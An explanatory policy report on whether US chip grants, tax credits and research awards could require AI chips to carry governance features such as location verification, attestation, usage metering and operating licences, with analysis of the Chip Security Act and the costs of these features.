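# Tying semiconductor subsidies and public computing to governed AI chips

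## What is governed hardware, and what would a subsidy condition ask for?

Governed hardware means computer chips with functions that let someone other than the owner check or limit where and how the chips run. In AI policy, these chips are the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A *governed chip* is an AI chip with at least one such function, called a *governance feature*.

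Governments already spend money on chip factories, chip research, national supercomputers and data centres in friendly countries. A conditional subsidy is money or computing time that a recipient gets only if it meets a requirement. Governments could make governed chips the requirement, or pay for the governance features directly. How much either would achieve depends on additionality, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the money. Paying a buyer who would have accepted governed chips without payment does not change that buyer's choice.

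### From designer to user

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD decides what a chip contains and writes its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the chip. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into racks. Cloud companies buy the racks and rent out computing time to users, who run their models on it. The largest AI developers both rent from cloud companies and operate their own data centres.

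The chip's designer decides whether a feature exists. The foundry makes what the design file contains, and a server maker can add a security component to the board but cannot change the processor. It is less settled who decides whether a feature is switched on. By default, the machine's owner decides what software to install, but the designer can require the feature to be on in its terms of business, and a government can require it in an export licence.

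Nvidia used its terms of business in this way on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Although Nvidia gave no start date, the announcement matters for additionality, because a subsidy that asked these companies for location reports would be paying for something Nvidia had already said it would require.

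### The features

Location verification is the feature closest to wide use. GPS is no help, because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The usual method instead times a chip's replies to a server at a known place. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, outlined it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and in practice it runs roughly as follows:

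1. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which establishes which chip replied.
4. The server measures the time between sending and receiving. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip took time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light.

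Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in that city receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. Light covers about 1,200 km in that time, so the chip is within 600 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, and a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. Slow equipment and winding cables make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method needs landmarks fairly near the big data centres (IAPS estimated 100 to 500 new ones). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but too rough to identify a building.

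An owner could defeat the check in two ways. One is to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine near the landmark answer with it, which takes skill and physical access. The other is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A missing response doesn't show where the chip has gone, so location verification alone gives investigators a list of chips they still have to ask about.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or software. The signature in step 2 above is the simplest case. A fuller version adds a fingerprint of the firmware the chip is running, so a remote party can confirm that nobody has altered the firmware. Google already does this to check that chips in its own data centres are uncompromised, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security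 (CNAS). The other features depend on attestation, because a reading from a chip is unreliable if the owner could have rewritten the software that produced it.

Usage metering records how much computation a chip has done, or what kind. The chip would keep the count inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off part of the processor that the owner cannot tamper with using ordinary software, and would report signed totals. An outside party could add up the totals across a cluster and compare them with a legal threshold, without seeing the model or the data. CNAS gives the example of a developer proving how much computation, or which dataset, it used in a particular training run. A developer could still leave some chips out of the total, so metering also needs a register of who owns which chips, and probably some inspections.

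An operating licence is the only one of the four features that can stop a chip from working. A security module ties the chip to a licence key that expires unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews it. If the owner acquired the chip in breach of export rules, or refuses a legally required verification, the key lapses and the chip stops working. Critics call this a kill switch. Some companies already sell hardware on these terms for commercial reasons.

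Basic versions of several of these features can run on chips already in data centres. Researchers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processor already contains the necessary key. It would still need a firmware update, which could take as little as six months by one IAPS estimate. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its Fleet Intelligence announcement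 two weeks later makes it easy to believe.

CNAS thought firmware could also provide an early form of operating licence on exported chips. New silicon is needed when the owner is an adversary, because commercial security features do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent mark, or tamper-proof, so that interference fails. A subsidy's firmware condition could therefore apply to machines the recipient already owns, while a silicon condition could apply only to future chips whose designs are unfinished.

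### Two purposes, two sets of buyers

Advocates want to use governed chips to enforce export controls, which in practice mostly means keeping advanced American chips out of China. They also want to use governed chips to verify large training runs, so that a regulator or treaty partner can trust what an AI developer reports about the models it is building. CNAS presents export enforcement as the near-term use and training-run verification as a later one.

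The buyers who matter for export enforcement are middlemen. Smuggling usually starts with a legal import by a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, Grunewald told Transformer. The company relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Location verification is well suited to this problem because the offence is moving the chip. It does nothing about a Chinese firm that rents computing time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, because those chips are where they are allowed to be.

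For training runs, the buyers who matter are the few companies with enough chips to train a frontier model, and the cloud companies that supply them. The locations of their data centres, many of which are in the United States, are already known, so verifying the location of their chips adds little. A verifier would need metering and attestation of the workload, which are less mature and more intrusive. A programme could therefore fully succeed in putting location verification into Southeast Asian neoclouds without improving the verification of training runs.

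### Where public money could enter

Public money can join the supply chain at several points, and the recipients control different things.

| Route | Who receives it | What the recipient could promise |
|---|---|---|
| Factory grant | A foundry, or a firm that both designs and makes chips | How and where it manufactures; a pure foundry does not choose the features |
| Tax credit | Whoever builds or equips the plant | Much the same, but through a tax return instead of a negotiated contract |
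| Research award | A university, a security laboratory or a chip designer | To develop a feature and publish the design |
| Public research computing | The operator of a publicly funded machine, and the researchers with time on it | To buy governed chips and keep the features on |
| Partnership abroad | A foreign government or its cloud companies | To accept location checks and inspections |
| Direct payment | A chip designer | To build a feature into its products |

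A usable condition has to specify how a feature will be used and enforced, as well as naming it. For example, a grant contract with a cloud company in Malaysia might require every AI chip in the subsidised data centre to respond to a location challenge once a week, name the body that runs the landmark servers, and give the company thirty days to explain a missed reply. It would probably also need a clawback, a clause that makes the company repay the money if it breaks the condition. A contract that required only chips *capable* of location verification would change very little, since Nvidia's H100 already meets that test.

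Governments could also encourage governed chips without spending public money. CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise chip designers easier access to foreign markets if they built a specified set of security features. For instance, it could undertake not to extend export controls to new countries, or relax its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China. The proposal is modelled on the advance market commitments that governments have used for vaccines, which are binding promises to buy, or open a market for, a product once it meets a specification. CNAS reasoned that export restrictions cost designers so much revenue that access would motivate them without a grant. Anyone arguing for subsidies has to explain why they would work better than market access.

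### The Chip Security Act

The most developed attempt to write governance features into American law is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Foster and others introduced a companion bill in the House. The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered data-centre AI chip that leaves the country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which includes countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

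Before writing any rule, the Secretary must "develop incentives for facilitating industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms and analyse what they would cost. A second round of assessments, due within two years of enactment and then annually for three more, repeats both duties for stronger mechanisms. It also adds estimates of any loss of chip performance and the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. But the text creates no fund, specifies no amount and does not define an incentive. Its most concrete reward, which is close to the CNAS idea, is the possibility of looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. The Secretary's report to Congress, due after 210 days, must include any recommendations for such changes. Commerce could read "incentives" to include subsidies, but it would have to find the money elsewhere.

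The Act would not necessarily produce governed chips either. Its definition of a mechanism includes location verification by timed signals, but also periodic on-site audits or inventories, and periodic "attestations" by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. An attestation here is a statement signed by a corporate officer, not by a chip. Commerce would choose among these options and could vary them by region and by company. A large American cloud company might satisfy the law with a signed declaration, while a neocloud in Johor might have to verify its chips' locations by timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which discusses the version that a House committee passed in March, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler may have time to move the evidence.

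The June text also has a list of exclusions, and their wording needs care. Nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to do certain things, which is weaker than forbidding them. The list covers:

- applying any requirement to chips inside the United States
- treating the requirements as applicable to a foundry, unless it also designs the chips
- mandating location verification that requires physical changes to hardware
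- requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting a chip to a set area).

The weaker wording makes little difference for domestic chips, because the Act's requirements apply only to exports, but it may matter for hardware changes. The first rule is limited to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, which suggests firmware, inspections and paperwork. In the later round, the Secretary "may" require enhanced mechanisms, which on a plain reading allows Commerce to require new silicon but does not oblige it to.

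A waiver covers the case in which foreign chips without such features become plentiful. The Secretary could lift any requirement, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that full use of existing export-control powers has not solved the problems caused by a sufficient volume of uncovered foreign chips. Losing a few sales to Huawei would not meet these conditions. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

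If a law requiring location checks on exported chips takes effect, subsidies for those checks would mostly duplicate a legal duty. Subsidies could still address what the law would not cover, namely operating licences and the gaps that matter for training runs (chips on American soil, metering and tamper-proof hardware).

Its passage now looks likely. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measure needed and, citing Bloomberg, that the package was expected to be released within days. As of 4 December the negotiators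 had not published the final text, so it was unclear whether the June wording on incentives, exclusions and the waiver remained.

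## Can chip grants and tax credits carry such a condition?

The Chip Security Act would provide no money for incentives, but the Commerce Department has money for chips under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The 2022 law provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit for building chip plants (section 48D of the tax code). Commerce could write a governance condition into a grant recipient's contract, but Congress would have to change the law to attach one to the tax credit.

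### How a grant acquires its conditions

A company that wants a factory grant applies to the CHIPS Program Office, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the office is interested in the project, it negotiates an award agreement with the company. NIST's guidance for applicants leaves the terms fairly open, so they can cover anything the company promised in its application, plus "conditions to mitigate project or applicant specific risks". If the company breaks a term, Commerce can withhold payments, end the award, demand the money back or start proceedings to bar the company from federal funding.

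Companies receive most of the money in stages, as they reach milestones such as installing equipment. *Semiconductors* (2026), an August audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that each milestone has an "anticipated" date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a due date, after which it loses the payment. The whole project also has a clawback date, and if the company misses it, Commerce may demand earlier payments back. Commerce could enforce a governance condition the same way. It might, for instance, hold back a tenth of the grant until an independent laboratory had confirmed that a feature worked.

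The statute itself requires three clawbacks:

- **Delay.** Commerce recovers a growing share of the award if the project does not start and finish by its target dates, unless something outside the company's control caused the delay.
- **Expansion abroad.** For ten years from the award, the recipient may not materially expand chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern", which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Commerce can recover the full award.
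- **Shared technology.** The recipient may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, where the technology raises national security concerns. Here Commerce must recover the full award.

The China restrictions, usually called guardrails, are quite precise. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreement records the capacity of each existing factory, for example in wafers started per year. Adding a production line or cleanroom space counts as a material expansion if it raises that capacity by more than 5% over the ten years, or 10% at plants making older types of chip. A new factory also counts, unless it makes older chips sold mainly in the local market. The recipient must tell Commerce about any significant expansion it plans.

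A governance condition would need the same parts: a quantity to measure, a starting figure, a duty to report and a penalty. It would be harder to write in one respect, because a designer that has its chips made in a subsidised factory has not signed a CHIPS agreement. The guardrails bind only companies that have signed one, and they restrict what the recipient and its affiliates do.

### The tax credit

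A company that builds a qualifying plant can claim the Section 48D credit, a share of its investment, on its tax return without negotiation. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* gives the current rate as 35%, up from 25% for property that entered service before 2026. If the credit exceeds the tax a company owes, the law lets the company treat the credit as a tax payment and receive the excess in cash.

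The credit does not cover plants whose construction begins after 31 December 2026. A plant begun by then can still earn the credit when its equipment enters service, which may be years later. Several proposals in Congress would move the deadline. In August, the Senate Finance Committee's leaders from both parties called for an extension. In November, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would add five years. 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that the bill had gone to that committee. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, opposes an extension, arguing for the libertarian Cato Institute that letting the credit expire is the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres.

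The credit has a similar China restriction. The tax code denies the credit to foreign entities of concern and requires a company to repay it if the company materially expands chip manufacturing in a country of concern within ten years. Congress wrote those rules, and the Treasury can interpret them, but it could not decide by regulation that a plant qualifies only if its products support location verification. If Congress added that condition, it would apply to every claimant on the same terms, and no company could negotiate it away.

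The credit is usually worth much more than the grant. It pays $7 billion on $20 billion of qualifying investment, while Commerce's grants to large manufacturers have typically covered 5 to 15% of a project's cost, or $1 billion to $3 billion for a plant of that size. A manufacturer that disliked a condition in its grant could therefore turn the grant down and keep most of its subsidy. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona without any new grant. Tariff threats and demand for AI chips probably explain that decision better than CHIPS conditions do, but the decision still suggests the company can manage without further grants.

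### The money goes to manufacturers

By mid-July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO. Intel's award was $7.9 billion, TSMC's up to $6.6 billion, Micron's more than $6 billion and Samsung's $4.7 billion, so these four manufacturers account for roughly four-fifths of the total. Smaller recipients on NIST's award list include Hemlock, which purifies silicon, and HP, which was awarded up to $53 million for a site in Oregon.

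Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and have received no factory grant. They also do not claim the section 48D tax credit for design work, which the credit excludes. The two largest American chip subsidies therefore go to companies that mostly do not decide whether an AI chip has governance features. Intel is the main exception because it both designs AI processors and makes chips, though it sells far fewer AI processors than Nvidia.

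Commerce could get around this mismatch by making a foundry impose the condition on its customers, or by paying designers through research awards. Congress could also create a tax credit for design and attach the condition to it.

### A condition on a foundry's customers

Suppose a foundry's award agreement barred the subsidised plant from making data-centre AI chips above a set performance level unless the designer certified that the chips support location verification and attestation.

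TSMC is the foundry that matters most here, and its Arizona plant began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in 2025. TSMC could not easily check the features itself, because a design file shows the circuits but not the firmware, which the designer writes separately and can change after the chip leaves the factory. TSMC would have to rely on a certificate from the designer. Foundries already do something similar for export controls. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule presumes that a chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches that it is not.

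A designer that refused to certify could move its order to one of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which would take production away from the factory the subsidy was meant to support. Commerce could prevent this by applying the condition to all of TSMC's plants, but TSMC would then have to police its largest customers worldwide in return for $6.6 billion, a small fraction of the $165 billion it had committed to Arizona by March 2025. TSMC would probably refuse, and it could do so because it signed its agreement in 2024 and Commerce cannot add terms without its consent.

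Commerce could probably put a customer condition into a new award under its existing powers, though its legal authority would be stronger if Congress authorised one. But few new awards remain, because Commerce has committed about 89% of the $35.5 billion available for factory incentives, leaving less than $4 billion. The five companies that joined the programme between August 2025 and July 2026 make magnets, refined metals and power semiconductors, not AI processors.

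Commerce has slightly more room to add a condition to existing agreements. As of April 2026, it still had about $18 billion to pay out, and it had amended the agreements of 14 recipients since January 2025. A company that wanted a later deadline might accept a governance condition in exchange. But Congress seems reluctant to use foundries this way, given that the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes them unless they also design the chips.

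The European Union already sets a condition on whom a foundry serves. Under its Chips Act of 2023, a new plant can apply for a status that speeds up permits and helps it win approval for national subsidies. In return, it must accept "priority-rated orders" during a declared shortage, which means making critical chips ahead of other customers' orders. TSMC and its partners accepted that obligation for their plant in Dresden, which has €5 billion in German aid. So a foundry will let a government put some orders first in an emergency, but that is a much smaller request than turning away Nvidia's designs in normal times. The law also does not specify governance features for the chips. The European Commission put a successor, Chips Act 2.0, on its work programme for 2026, and industry groups have asked for it to support design as well as manufacturing. Even with a design subsidy, the EU would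 have limited influence over AI chips, because the main designers are American.

### A condition on a designer's research award

A research award could go directly to a chip designer. The agreement might require the company to build a tamper-evident security module, have an outside team try to break it, license the design for free to other American designers, and include it in its own next AI processor.

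Commerce needs no new law for this. The statute behind the CHIPS research programme lists four technical areas for a national semiconductor centre to emphasise, including "metrology for security and supply chain verification" (metrology is the science of measurement). Commerce's current call for proposals covers all four and names AI as a particular interest. Under the call, recipients may have to give the government a return, such as a licence to their intellectual property. A free licence for other designers would go only slightly further.

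Money also became available when Commerce cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. Most of this was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, the non-profit that was to run the national centre. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements after the cancellations. Commerce has since promised at least $4 billion to individual companies, largely for quantum computing, materials and components. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a wider move in Washington from subsidising foundries to supporting many layers of AI computing.

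One of the new projects comes close to governed hardware. In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. OBSIDIA Semiconductors would receive up to $34 million of this to develop ways of identifying counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them, so that buyers can trace where parts came from. This would help a buyer establish that a chip is genuine, but not where it is running or what it is doing. The letter of intent does show that Commerce is willing to fund hardware security research under this programme.

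Start-ups, universities and security laboratories could comply with most of the draft condition, and Commerce could check their work by testing a prototype. But these applicants could not promise to put the module into a processor that sells in large numbers, as Nvidia and AMD could. Those two companies can refuse the condition by not applying, and a research award of about $50 million would matter little to either compared with control over its main product.

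Research money would therefore do more to remove a technical objection than to secure adoption. If a tested, freely licensed module existed, Commerce could more easily require one in an export rule, and designers would find it harder to call the requirement infeasible. That could help considerably, because tamper-proofing and usage metering are still immature. The designer, or a regulator, would still decide whether to adopt the module.

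### A condition on a tax credit for chip design

A tax credit for chip design would reach the companies that choose the features, and on a larger scale. The main proposal before the U.S. Congress, the *Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research Act of 2025* (the STAR Act), would extend section 48D to chip design. Until the end of 2036, a company could claim 25% of its spending on U.S. design work, including wages, supplies, rented computing and outside contractors. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but it had not moved beyond introduction as of July 2026, according to the bill tracker PRIA.

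Industry wants this credit. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) endorsed the STAR Act as a way to match foreign competitors' support, and SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials makers, asked Congress in July to add chip design to section 48D. Congress does not have to create the credit, so it can use it to bargain.

The bill contains no governance condition, but it would incidentally pay for some governance work because design qualifies if it relates to a "new or improved function". Design done after a chip goes on sale generally does not qualify, but firmware and software are exceptions. A designer that wrote location-verification firmware for a processor already on the market could probably claim a quarter of the cost.

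That would be a weak incentive. If a hypothetical designer spent $2 billion on a new AI processor, including $20 million on governance features, the credit would pay $500 million, of which $5 million would be for the features. The designer would still save $15 million by leaving them out.

Now suppose the law allowed the credit for a data-centre AI chip only if the chip included the features. Leaving them out would still save the company $15 million, but it would lose the other $495 million. That is a much stronger incentive, although most of the money would pay for design work that the company was going to do anyway. A cheaper version would give every designer the basic credit and add a bonus for governed chips. In this example, one extra percentage point would be worth $20 million, enough to cover the whole engineering cost of the features. It would not persuade a company that expected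 to lose foreign customers over them.

Nvidia and AMD could comply, as could Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres. Including Google and Amazon matters for verifying training runs, because a condition on exports does not cover the chips they use domestically. Any of these companies could refuse the condition by giving up the credit. It would lose less than the example implies, because the STAR Act lets companies claim the ordinary research credit instead of the design credit on the same spending. Designers outside the United States, such as Huawei, would not be affected.

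This version needs an Act of Congress. Tax officials cannot test a security module, so Commerce or an approved laboratory would have to certify each design. Companies also spend on design years before a chip goes on sale, so the law would have to recover the credit if the finished chip lacked the features or the company later disabled them. The STAR Act needs an update even without this condition. Its sponsors wrote it when the factory credit was 25%, and it would cut the current 35% rate back to that level.

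Two of its sponsors, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, also backed the Chip Security Act when it was introduced in the House, so combining the two ideas would not require a new coalition, at least on paper. But the companies lobbying for the design credit would presumably fight a condition that put $500 million at risk over a feature they might not want.

### What the government has asked for instead

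Since 2025 the government has used its bargaining power mainly to acquire shares. The largest deal was with Intel, which announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake costing $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already promised: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

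The government's part-ownership of Intel gives it little influence over what the company builds. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The agreement also ended the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. According to GAO, Commerce dropped the project milestones Intel had not yet reached and no longer requires reports on them. Intel was the large grant recipient best placed to put governance features into its own AI chips, and Commerce now has less influence over it than before the deal.

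One term in the agreement does work like a condition. The government received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. If the market price is above $20 when the government exercises the warrant, Intel's other shareholders lose money, so they have a reason to keep the foundry. Commerce could in principle write a similar warrant that took effect only if a designer shipped AI chips without agreed features. The penalty would grow with the company's share price, and Commerce would not have to recover money the company had already spent. A start-up that needed the cash might accept these terms, but Nvidia would have no reason to.

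Equity has since become a regular term. USA Rare Earth gave Commerce shares worth $277 million in return for a $277 million grant. Commerce will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each of the seven companies in the July 2026 letters of intent, which still need final approval. Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, reported similar final awards in September: up to $375 million for GlobalFoundries and up to $100 million each for four quantum-computing companies. In October, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026), Commerce signed letters with four more companies, mostly for research on power electronics.

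These deals show that companies will accept a costly new term when they want the money enough. The seven companies in July included Extropic, which is developing an unusual kind of AI processor and stands to receive up to $75 million. Commerce could have asked it for attestation as well as shares. However, giving up shares does not require a company to redesign a product or explain a new restriction to its customers, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence of how it would respond to a governance condition.

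### Do extra conditions slow factories down?

The main objection to a governance condition is that chip subsidies have already carried too many conditions. When Commerce opened applications in February 2023, it required companies seeking more than $150 million to plan childcare for their workers and to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The CHIPS Act itself required locally prevailing wages for construction workers, and federal environmental law added reviews. Critics of this "everything-bagel liberalism", as the columnist Ezra Klein called it, argued that each aim might be reasonable alone but that together they would delay factories and put companies off.

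The Trump administration agrees with the critics. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the Commerce Department to remove "extraneous" policy requirements from CHIPS-funded manufacturing projects, but also to explore location verification for advanced AI chips. Officials evidently like location verification but dislike attaching conditions to subsidies, so they are more likely to pursue it through export rules than through grants.

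The record gives the objection only modest support. TSMC's chairman said in March 2023 that some of the conditions were unacceptable, yet TSMC signed an agreement in November 2024. Many other companies were interested in grants despite the conditions. Commerce reported more than 600 expressions of interest by early 2024, and makers of the most advanced chips had requested over $70 billion when it planned to give them $28 billion. Conditions can still raise public costs, because a company can ask for a larger grant to cover childcare or paperwork, and the public then gets fewer factories for its money.

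The evidence on delay is similar. GAO found that recipients other than Intel had completed 24 milestones by April 2026, all by the contractual due date and about half by the earlier anticipated date. One recipient pushed two projects back by two years and told GAO it did so to add another project that it could open sooner. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers when its first Arizona plant slipped from 2024 to 2025. There is no sign that childcare or profit-sharing conditions caused these delays. Environmental review is a more plausible cause, and Congress was worried enough about it to exempt many CHIPS projects in October 2024. But the milestone figures cover only companies that signed, and they leave out the time spent negotiating. More than two years passed between the CHIPS Act and TSMC's final award, and it is hard to tell how much of that time was due to the extra conditions.

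The China guardrails are the best evidence that chipmakers will accept a serious security condition in return for a subsidy. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had factories in China, and all three signed agreements that limited expansion there for ten years.

The companies did get easier terms first. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule From Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a law firm's guide for clients, describes what changed after Commerce received 27 comments from industry. The draft rule had restricted any transaction of $100,000 or more, and the final rule left the threshold to each negotiation. The expansion limit originally applied to related companies linked by 50% ownership, and Commerce raised that to 80%. It also exempted most research partnerships that were already under way. American export controls were already making it difficult to expand advanced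 production in China, so the guardrails sometimes added little to the limits a company already faced. The guardrails do go further than export controls in places, for example by covering joint research on technology that needs no export licence.

The guardrails, which are in the statute, have also lasted better than the terms Commerce introduced itself. By July 2025 Commerce had negotiated profit-sharing for 27 of 40 projects. By April 2026 it had removed the term from two projects and revised it for a third, and it had agreed to drop childcare requirements from some awards. By contrast, according to Crowell & Moring, Commerce concluded in 2023 that the law required it to recover the full award from a company that broke the rule on shared technology. If a governance condition existed only in award agreements, Commerce could drop it as easily as the childcare requirements, perhaps before the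 first chip designed to meet it reached the market.

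## What do the features cost, and can money remove the obstacle?

A governance feature can cost money in four ways: engineers have to build it, someone has to run the checks, it may slow the chip, and some customers may distrust it and buy a different chip. Location verification in firmware is cheap to build and run, so there is little for a subsidy to cover. Tamper-resistant hardware costs more, and public money could help pay for it. Nvidia's main worry seems to be losing customers, which a subsidy would do little to prevent.

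### Building and running location checks

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) estimates that setting up a location verification scheme and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, assuming the scheme runs entirely in software on existing chips. A higher IAPS estimate, which Transformer reported, covers the landmark servers: 100 to 500 new ones at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would run only ten servers for four years.

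Renting may explain much of the gap. The team that demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 used Google's cloud servers instead of building its own. If renting cut the price to, say, $2,500 per server per year, $1 million would pay for 100 servers for four years.

The number of servers needed depends on the precision a regulator wants. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical note that shares its title with the IAPS report, cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Matching that precision everywhere might take more than 500 servers. But export enforcement mostly has to tell one country from another, and it does not need landmarks across the United States.

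A network of 500 servers covering a million chips would cost $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 a chip. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The checks would therefore cost about 0.05% of a chip's price each year. If the network covered only 100,000 chips, they would cost $125 a chip, still only 0.5% of the price.

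The engineering cost is also small. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Even if it took twenty engineers a year at $500,000 each, the update would cost $10 million, or a one-off $10 a chip.

These figures exclude other work that the checks require. Data-centre owners must change their firewalls so that chips can reach the landmarks. Someone must also repeat odd measurements, because network faults can make an honest owner look suspicious, and visit sites whose chips stop replying. If 500 visits a year cost $20,000 each (an invented but plausible figure), they would add $10 million and nearly double the running cost.

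Those visits would probably fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. The server network would cost less than 3% of that. Avellar judges that BIS would be short of resources even with the full amount, so a few million dollars for investigators would probably improve enforcement more than the same money paid to chip buyers.

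### Are inspections a cheaper alternative?

Governments could send inspectors to data centres without changing the chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whose team reviewed five kinds of verification method, including video inspections and inventory software. The team assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals, which the team calls "ping-based" verification, met all four criteria.

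The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. A simulation depends on its assumptions, but this consistency suggests that no single assumption determines the ranking. The result also makes sense because repeating a ping costs almost nothing, while every inspection needs a person on site.

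Avellar points out that ping-based checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. CSET therefore favours a ping-based system with a few inspections.

The checks do not need to stop much smuggling to be worth their cost. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If a $12.5 million network stopped 1% of that annual flow, it would cost about $5,600 for each chip it kept out, less than a quarter of the chip's price. CSET cautions that nobody knows how much smuggling the checks would deter.

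### Slower chips

Location verification should barely slow a chip, since each check takes only a few short messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that security mechanisms would need more components, power and processing, and that even slight slowdowns matter at scale. It gives no measurements. Its argument is weak for location checks on chips that already hold the necessary key, but stronger for usage metering and workload attestation.

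Those features rely on a trusted execution environment, the sealed-off part of the processor. Nvidia sells a version of this as "confidential computing", which encrypts data whenever it leaves the GPU. In 2024 benchmarks on the H100, it slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. It slows training more, because the GPUs constantly exchange data. In a 2025 experiment with four GPUs, each training step took about eight times as long on average. Nvidia built encryption into the links between its newer Blackwell chips, and says they run at nearly full speed with encryption on. If that holds for clusters of many thousands of chips, most of this slowdown will disappear.

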